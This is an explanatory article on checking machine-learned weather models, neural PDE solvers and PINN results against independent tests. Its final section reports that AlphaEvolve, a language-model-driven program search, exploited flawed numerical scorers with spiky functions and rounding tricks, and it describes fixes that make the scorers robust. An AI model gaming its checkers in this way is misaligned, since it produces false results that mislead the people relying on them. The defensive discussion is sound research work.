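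### Models trained on probabilistic scores

Many newer weather models produce an ensemble, and several train on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\mathbb E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'|.$$

Here $y$ is what happened, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. Lower scores are better. In the example with two towns, an ensemble with half its members at 30 m/s and half at 10 m/s scores $10-5=5$ in each town. An ensemble with every member at 20 m/s scores 10, so blurring no longer gives a better score.

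If the score is computed separately for each place, it still can't detect errors in how the places vary together. An ensemble that drew the wind in each town independently would also score 5, but half of its members would contain two storms or none. Spectra and other tests of spatial patterns can detect this error.

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four probabilistic models with an ECMWF ensemble. FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and GenCast learn entirely from data, and all three had realistic energy spectra. The first two train on CRPS, while GenCast generates forecasts from noise by diffusion. The spectrum was not a held-out test for FourCastNet 3, because that model's loss also includes a score computed from the spectrum.

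No model's loss included the transfer of energy between scales. In the ECMWF ensemble, energy at small scales fell over 108 hours and energy at the largest scales rose, as theory predicts for large-scale atmospheric flow. GenCast and AIFS-ENS gained energy at small scales. FourCastNet 3 showed little overall change at those scales, apart from an artificial peak near 400 km. NeuralGCM-ENS, a hybrid that solves the large-scale flow with conventional equations, came closest to the expected transfer. But it had too little energy at wavelengths below about 570 km, which is close to the limit of the spectral score used in its training.

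The comparison uses a single starting date, and a change in energy at one scale doesn't directly measure transfer, because dissipation changes it too. Chen and colleagues suspect that GenCast and AIFS-ENS gain small-scale energy because they use noise with no spatial pattern, but they didn't retrain either model to check, so it's unclear how much the objective contributed. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) also reports that energy grew in FourCastNet 3, while most models trained on squared error lost energy.

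A weather map can have a perfect spectrum and still be unrealistic. Shifting each of its waves by a different random distance leaves the spectrum unchanged but destroys every storm and front. Evaluation frameworks such as *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) therefore combine spectra with conservation budgets and balances between variables.

### The missing butterfly effect

In the real atmosphere, small errors grow faster than large ones. Suppose an error takes four days to spread from medium to large scales, two days to reach medium scales from smaller ones, one day for the step before that, and so on. The error then reaches the large scales within eight days, however small it was at the start. This finite limit on forecast time is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. If all errors grew at the same rate, making the initial error ten times smaller would always add the same amount of forecast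 time.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran an AI model from almost identical starting states. The differences between the forecasts grew only slowly, with no sign of the butterfly effect. They tested more models in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2026), and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early growth, but only from numerical noise. If rounding introduces a difference larger than the one under test, the forecasts separate at once whatever the model has learned, so a model judged by its growth curve alone can appear to reproduce the effect when it doesn't.

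In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a loss that favours averages causes networks to miss the butterfly effect. They trained 12 networks on Lorenz 96, a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. The networks had the same architecture and squared-error loss but different training data. Those trained on only the slow variables at long time intervals forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. In a network trained on all the variables at every time step, small initial differences grew rapidly at first, much as they do in the true system. Since every network used the same loss, the effect was missing because the training data left out information.

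Training on the complete data made forecasts of the slow variables about seven times worse. Errors in the fast variables spread to the slow ones, and a network that never sees the fast variables can learn their average influence without picking up this error growth. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in the four published versions of Pangu-Weather. With a 24-hour step, small errors grew slowly and forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days. With a one-hour step, small errors grew much faster and forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. This is weaker evidence than the Lorenz experiment, because the one-hour model takes 24 times as many steps and so has more chances to add its own errors. The one-hour model also produced more variation at the smallest scales than is physically possible.

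A network trained to predict past weather from present weather was useful for 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days for forward prediction. Friction and mixing should make a backward calculation unstable almost immediately. The network had learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere, without many of the fast processes that make the atmosphere irreversible.

A model that fails these tests may still be the better choice for a five-day forecast of large weather systems. The failures matter more for estimating how far ahead the weather can be predicted, or for simulating a climate for which no training data exist.

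### Long runs of learned PDE solvers

Neural PDE solvers trained on simulations usually predict one short time step at a time. Users cover a longer period by feeding each prediction back in as the next input, which is called a rollout. The training states usually come from a reference solver, so the training data may include few of the slightly wrong states that the network's own predictions produce.

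*Bridging Spectral Operator Learning and U-Net Hierarchies* (2026) compared a new solver, SpectraNet, with the widely used Fourier neural operator (FNO) on rollouts of two-dimensional fluid flow from 200 starting states. The FNO's average vorticity energy was 6.7 at step 20, but by step 50 it had reached 36 million and all 200 runs had diverged. The paper estimates that one FNO step can multiply an error by about 1.84, and a low one-step error is only weak evidence that this factor is small. At that rate, ten steps turn an error of 0.1% into one of 45%.

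SpectraNet stayed bounded for all 100 steps, ten times as long as its training runs. This doesn't show that its flow was correct, since a solver whose flow faded to zero would also stay bounded. The paper's upper limit on its drift grows by about 2.6% of the vorticity's size per step, so after 100 steps it would allow an error 2.6 times as large as the vorticity.

Energy spectra can reveal a model's errors before a rollout fails. If the finest scales hold a ten-thousandth of a flow's energy, a network that omits only those scales has a relative squared error of 0.0001. Training on squared error therefore gives them little weight, which can contribute to a rollout's failure. *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?* (2026) cites earlier work on the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, in which errors at fine scales spread to larger ones.

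Parameter values outside the training range test whether a solver has learned the equation or only its behaviour in familiar conditions. *PDE-JEPA* (2026) compares its method with earlier solvers in this way. On a two-dimensional wave equation, five earlier solvers had relative errors of 61%, 68%, 100%, 115% and 151%, so three of them did no better than predicting zero everywhere. PDE-JEPA's error was 15.7%, up from 11.4% within the training range. On a fluid-flow problem, its error was 29%, still the lowest.

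Information missing from the training data explains at least some errors of this kind. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition* (2026) tested a trained solver on inputs with higher frequencies than any in its training data, and those frequencies dominated the error.

A model that is accurate at a few new parameter values can fail at values where the solution changes qualitatively. For example, a solver trained on the steady wake behind a cylinder at Reynolds numbers from 20 to 40 could pass a test at 45 and still predict a steady wake at 60, where the cylinder should shed vortices.

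## How can a solution be verified independently of its loss?

A user can measure a solver's error only when the correct solution is known, which it isn't for most problems worth solving. One way around this is to choose a solution first and then construct a problem that it solves.

### Manufactured solutions

In the method of manufactured solutions, the user chooses a function, puts it into the equation, and adds whatever is left over as a source term. The chosen function then solves the modified problem exactly. For the rod with one end in an ice bath and the other insulated, take

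$$u(x)=\sin\frac{\pi x}{2}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad -u''(x)=\frac{\pi^2}{4}\sin\frac{\pi x}{2}.$$

This sine function is zero at the cold end and has zero slope at the insulated end, where it reaches 1. It is therefore the exact temperature of a rod with the heat source on the right. The user gives the solver this source and compares the solver's output with the sine.

The comparison would expose a spurious PINN solution. Adding the staircase to the sine doesn't change the residuals at the nine collocation points, so the loss is still zero, but the value at the insulated end is 6 instead of 1.

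A manufactured solution can also expose mistakes in a conventional solver. The finite difference method with eleven points solved the unheated rod exactly. With the manufactured source, it gives 0.879 at the insulated end, an error of 12%. The error could come from a mistake in the method or just from the coarse grid, and refining the grid would show which.

### Observed order of accuracy

The error of a conventional method usually shrinks like a power $p$ of the grid spacing $h$. If spacings $h_1$ and $h_2$ give errors $E_1$ and $E_2$, the observed order of accuracy is

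$$p=\frac{\ln(E_1/E_2)}{\ln(h_1/h_2)}.$$

The differences used inside the rod have order 2, so halving the spacing should divide the error by four.

| Spacing | Error at the insulated end | Error after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1213 | 0.00206 |
| 0.05 | 0.0612 | 0.00051 |
| Observed order | 0.99 | 2.00 |

The original solver only reaches order 1 because, at the insulated end, it sets the difference between the last two values to zero. That difference estimates the slope half a cell before the end, where heat from the last half cell is still flowing past. Setting the slope there to the heat produced in that half cell restores order 2. The unheated rod couldn't reveal the flaw because its true slope is zero everywhere.

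Musah ran this test on the finite difference solver that supplied the reference for the swirling flow in a disk. Over four grids, the error in the vorticity fell from 0.027 to 0.0014, and the observed order of convergence on the two finest grids was 1.99. An earlier manufactured solution had given an order of −0.06, meaning that the errors grew slightly as the grid became finer. The failed test revealed that this solution had nonzero vorticity at the rim, which conflicts with the extra condition the solver imposes there.

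A steady order of convergence also lets the user estimate the error on the real problem, where the answer is unknown. If the order is 2 and the user halves the grid spacing, the remaining error is about a third of the change between the two results. The grid convergence index multiplies this estimate by a safety factor of 1.25. It was 0.53% for Musah's finest grid.

PINNs often don't show a clean order of convergence, because adding collocation points reduces only the sampling error. Suppose the sampling error is $h^2$ and the optimiser always leaves a further error of 0.001. Halving the spacing repeatedly from 0.1 then gives observed orders of 1.65, 1.11 and 0.49. In practice the optimiser's error also varies with the random seed, so a finer set of points can give a worse result. Mishra and Molinaro saw the error fall steadily on the heat equation as they added boundary points, so a steady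 trend is possible when training error doesn't dominate. Without a steady order, PINN users can't estimate the error from the change between two runs. They should repeat each level with several seeds and increase the network size and training time along with the number of points.

Passing the test on one manufactured problem verifies only part of a solver's behaviour. Musah ran the test with a viscosity of 1, but the benchmark uses 0.02, where the iteration used in the test stops converging. The test therefore supports the discretisation but provides little evidence that the solver works at the benchmark's viscosity. The test can also miss a faulty term that vanishes for the manufactured solution. If the chosen function doesn't depend on $y$, for example, the test can't detect mistakes in the $y$-derivatives. Most manufactured solutions are also smooth, so they don't test shocks or thin layers.

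A conventional solver applies the same steps to the manufactured problem and the real one, but a PINN has to be trained again for the real one, and the second run may end at a trivial solution even if the first didn't. Passing the manufactured test is therefore evidence about the code and the settings, but the network trained on the real problem still needs its own check.

### Comparison with an established solver

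The most direct check on that network is to solve the same problem with a conventional method. The user refines the conventional solution until its estimated error is far smaller than its difference from the network's solution. That difference is then the network's error. The two computations should share as little as possible, because if both read the flow speed from a file that lists 49 instead of 50, the comparison won't reveal the mistake. Where the equation has several solutions, as in the vortex-shedding comparison, a disagreement doesn't show which answer is wrong.

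The published evidence that conventional solvers are too slow to run for comparison, which one might consider the only reason to train a network, is weaker than it looks. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 82 papers that used machine learning to solve fluid-related PDEs and that compared its speed with that of a standard method. Of these, 76 claimed to beat the standard method, 4 reported doing worse, and 2 reported similar or mixed results.

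The 76 papers were judged by two rules. The comparison had to be at equal accuracy or equal run time, and the standard method had to be an efficient one for that equation. Sixty papers broke at least one rule, 14 passed, and 2 were doubtful.

Comparing the speeds of a network and a solver that are not equally accurate can greatly overstate the network's speed-up. Suppose a two-dimensional solver's work grows with the cube of the number of cells per side, because a finer grid also needs a shorter time step. Going from 64 cells per side to 8 then makes the solver 512 times faster. If the network is only as accurate as the coarse run, its speed-up over the fine run includes a factor of 512 that the solver could have gained by using the coarser grid.

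McGreivy and Hakim repeated the comparison for ten of the papers with stronger baselines. These are four of the results:

| Problem | Original claim for the network | Against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Incompressible flow, 2D | up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Convection, 1D | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation, 1D | 22–75 times faster | 4–10 times slower |
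| Poisson's equation, 2D | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

The stronger baseline beat the network in seven of the ten cases. The ten aren't a random sample, because the researchers mostly picked highly cited papers on simple geometries. But most PINN benchmarks in this field also use simple geometries, and a user can usually run a good conventional solver on those as a check.

They left PINNs out of the 76 papers because standard methods are already known to be faster on forward problems, where the equation and its conditions are given in full. They drew a separate random sample of 60 PINN papers on fluid-related equations and checked whether they mentioned this difference in speed. Only 7 of the 60 reported their efficiency relative to a standard solver, 5 of them in the abstract. Of the 76 papers that claimed an advantage, 61 reported it in the abstract.

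A wider sample of abstracts on machine learning for PDEs also suggests biased reporting. Of the 232 that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both positive and negative ones, and none mentioned only negative ones. McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that these counts don't prove bias. The scarcity of negative results makes it hard to estimate from the literature how often PINNs end up at spurious solutions, since a researcher who gets a flat line on one equation can publish the results for another. The search for the main review ended in April 2023 and covered only fluid-related forward problems, so its counts may not apply to more recent work or other fields.

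### Candidates for fluid singularities

Some problems have no conventional solution to compare with. In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025) used PINNs on one such problem, the search for singularities in which a smooth flow develops infinite gradients in a finite time. A singularity is unstable if the slightest disturbance diverts the flow from it. A step-by-step simulation makes small errors at each step, so it drifts away before reaching the singularity.

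The usual approach is to look for a flow that keeps its shape while it shrinks and steepens. Burgers' equation without viscosity, $u_t+uu_x=0$, shows how this works. Substituting

$$u(x,t)=(1-t)^{\lambda}\,U(y), \qquad y=\frac{x}{(1-t)^{1+\lambda}}$$

removes time from the problem and leaves an equation for the profile $U$:

$$-\lambda U+\big((1+\lambda)\,y+U\big)\,U'=0.$$

The gradient of $u$ is $U'(y)/(1-t)$, which becomes infinite at $t=1$. Apart from zero and the straight line $U=-y$, the profiles of interest satisfy

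$$y=-U-C\,|U|^{1/\lambda}\,U, \qquad C>0.$$

They are smooth at the origin only when $1/\lambda$ is an even whole number, so $\lambda$ must be $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac16$ and so on. The largest value gives the stable singularity, and smaller values give increasingly unstable ones.

In this setting, a residual loss can easily miss a wrong value of $\lambda$. For example, $\lambda=0.4$ isn't allowed, but a profile still exists there. Its first three derivatives are continuous, and the fourth is infinite at the origin. A smooth network can follow this profile very closely, so its residual will be small even though no smooth solution exists at that $\lambda$. Separating the right values of $\lambda$ from the wrong ones takes a very accurate network and a close look at the residual near the origin.

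Wang and colleagues also encountered two familiar failures. Without further conditions, the network learns the zero function, so they fix the value of one field at a chosen point. Training on the residual alone can give spiky solutions that are accurate only near the training points, so they also penalise the residual's first and second derivatives.

They built each solution's symmetry and decay at infinity into small networks, and trained them with a Gauss–Newton optimiser, which uses information about the curvature of the loss. This reduced the largest residual to about $10^{-8}$, and more training hardly improved it. For four of the solutions, they then trained a second network to correct the first one's error. The correction is small, so its equation is almost linear and much easier to solve.

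| Equation | Solutions | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba–Córdoba–Fontelos (CCF), a one-dimensional model | stable and first unstable | about $10^{-13}$ |
| CCF | second unstable | about $10^{-7}$ |
| Flow in a porous medium | stable and three unstable | $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
| Boussinesq, closely related to the 3D Euler equations with a boundary | stable and three unstable | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |

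A residual of $10^{-13}$ is close to the limit of 64-bit arithmetic. Each of these values is the maximum over a dense grid of points chosen separately from the training points.

The stability of the solutions provides better independent evidence. Wang and colleagues linearised each equation around the network's solution and counted the directions in which a small disturbance grows, finding exactly $n$ for the $n$th unstable solution. The loss doesn't enforce this pattern, and there is no particular reason to expect it from a spurious profile. They also found a fourth unstable candidate for the Boussinesq equations, but couldn't determine its $\lambda$ reliably and list it as unvalidated. The steep gradients of the more unstable solutions had kept their residuals too high for the second network to help. A follow-up, *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision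 via Neural Networks* (2025), rescales these gradients, reports residuals near machine precision, and confirms a fourth unstable solution for the porous medium.

### From a small residual to a proof

Even a very small residual doesn't prove that an exact solution exists. For example, the equation $x^2+0.000001=0$ has a residual of one millionth at $x=0$ but no real solution.

A proof needs to know how the equation responds to small changes. Write the problem as $F(u)=0$ and let $\bar u$ be the approximate solution. Suppose that

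- the residual $F(\bar u)$ has size at most $\delta$;
- the linearised equation at $\bar u$ can be solved, and its solution is at most $K$ times as large as its right-hand side;
- the linearised equation changes at most $M$ times as fast as $u$ does.

The Newton–Kantorovich theorem then states that

$$K^2M\delta\le\tfrac12 \quad\text{implies an exact solution within } 2K\delta \text{ of } \bar u.$$

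For $x^2-2=0$ and the guess 1.414, the residual is 0.000604, $K=1/2.828$ and $M=2$. The product is 0.00015, which is below one half, so an exact solution lies within 0.00043 of the guess. The actual distance is 0.00021. The equation $x^2+0.000001=0$ has no real solution. Its linearisation at $x=0$ has no inverse, so $K$ is infinite and the theorem correctly does not guarantee a solution.

The condition also explains why researchers push residuals so low. With $M=10$, the residual must be below $5\times10^{-8}$ when $K=1{,}000$ and below $5\times10^{-12}$ when $K=100{,}000$. The constant $K$ acts as the stability constant but only has to hold near one candidate, so it is easier to bound than a constant that must hold for every possible function.

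All three numbers must be guaranteed bounds. The largest residual on a grid isn't one, and ordinary floating-point arithmetic adds rounding errors. Interval arithmetic deals with both problems. Bounding $K$ is usually the hardest part. A computer can check only finitely many of the infinitely many directions in which a PDE's solution can change, so mathematicians have to control the rest by hand. Once the bounds hold, it no longer matters how the candidate was found, and a badly trained network would fail the test.

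Some proofs work directly with the evolving flow and show that if it starts close enough to the approximate profile, it stays close up to the singularity. This approach suits stable singularities, where disturbances die away. For an unstable singularity, the proof also requires starting conditions that keep disturbances from growing in any unstable direction.

According to Wang and colleagues, a neural network first found the stable profile for the 3D Euler equations with a cylindrical boundary, and Chen and Hou then proved the singularity with computer assistance. Wang and colleagues published their own unstable solutions in September 2025 as numerical candidates. They considered the two most accurate CCF solutions precise enough for a proof, and listed a proof for the first unstable one as in preparation. They also predicted $\lambda$ for even more unstable solutions by extrapolating from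 formulas fitted to a handful of values.

Quanta Magazine's *Using AI, Mathematicians Find Hidden Glitches in Fluid Equations* (2026) relates these candidates to the million-dollar prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe viscous fluids, but makes clear that they belong to simpler versions of the problem. The hope is that they offer a route to the full problem, because highly unstable singularities form so fast that viscosity may not have time to stop them. However, none of the three systems is the Navier–Stokes equations, and both two-dimensional ones have a boundary, which can help stabilise a singularity. Proofs for every candidate in the table would still not solve the prize problem.

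### Numerical checkers that a search can exploit

Automated search tests a checker much harder than a single training run does. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to write and modify programs, scores their output, and builds on the best programs. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems and observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited faults in the scoring instead of solving the problem.

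In one documented case, the task was to find a function $f$ with as high a score as possible on

$$\frac{\min_{0\le t\le1}\int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int|f(x)|\,dx\right)^2}.$$

The score measures how well $f$ overlaps with every shifted copy of itself, up to a shift of 1. A constant function on an interval of length 2 scores 0.25. Mathematicians had already found functions that score about 0.37 and proved that none can exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the checker estimated the integrals numerically. Every time, the search eventually exploited the numerical integration by finding a highly irregular function with an impossibly high score. For instance, if a checker samples the overlap integral and the total integral at different points, a function with narrow spikes at the overlap's sample points gets a large estimated overlap and an estimated total near zero.

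A score above the proven upper bound is as easy to reject as an energy below the ground state. But many problems have no known upper bound close to the best score, so a modest false improvement would look like a discovery.

For this problem, Georgiev and colleagues suggest restricting the search to bounded step functions with a fixed step size. They haven't tested this on the same problem, but it improved the known bounds on several related ones. It works because the calculations for a step function are exact. Its integrals are finite sums, and the overlap changes linearly between shifts that are multiples of the step size. If a whole number of steps fits into the interval from 0 to 1, the minimum must therefore occur at one of those multiples, and a computer can check them all.

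On a different problem, the fault lay in the arithmetic. The task was to find a function that stops changing sign as early as possible. Georgiev and colleagues tried a fast checker in floating-point arithmetic, which they describe as leaky, and a slower one that uses exact fractions. The polynomial

$$(x-1)\big((x-3)^2-10^{-20}\big)$$

shows what can leak. It dips below zero just before $x=3$, or more precisely between $3-10^{-10}$ and $3+10^{-10}$, so its last sign change is just after 3. In 64-bit arithmetic, expanding the second factor gives a constant term of $9-10^{-20}$, which rounds to 9. The dip disappears, and the checker reports a last sign change at 1. A search that rewards early sign changes will tend to find such polynomials. With fractions there is no rounding, and the dip remains.

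Exact arithmetic is too slow for scoring millions of candidates, but a user can search with a fast checker and apply the exact one to the best results. Another option is a checker that can only underestimate a solution's quality. To measure a three-dimensional "sofa" that has to pass through a corridor with two bends, Georgiev and colleagues counted only the small cells that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This gave a guaranteed volume of 1.81, compared with an ordinary estimate of 1.84. The guaranteed volume is still larger than the estimated volumes of the two earlier designs, 1.74 and 1.77.

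A small numerical error is sometimes harmless because a theorem can show that an exact solution exists. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central one in eleven dimensions, one more than the previous record. The search minimised the total overlap between spheres, but rounding kept the overlap from reaching exactly zero. The researchers could still prove that an arrangement with no overlap exists, because the remaining overlap was small enough, below about $10^{-20}$.
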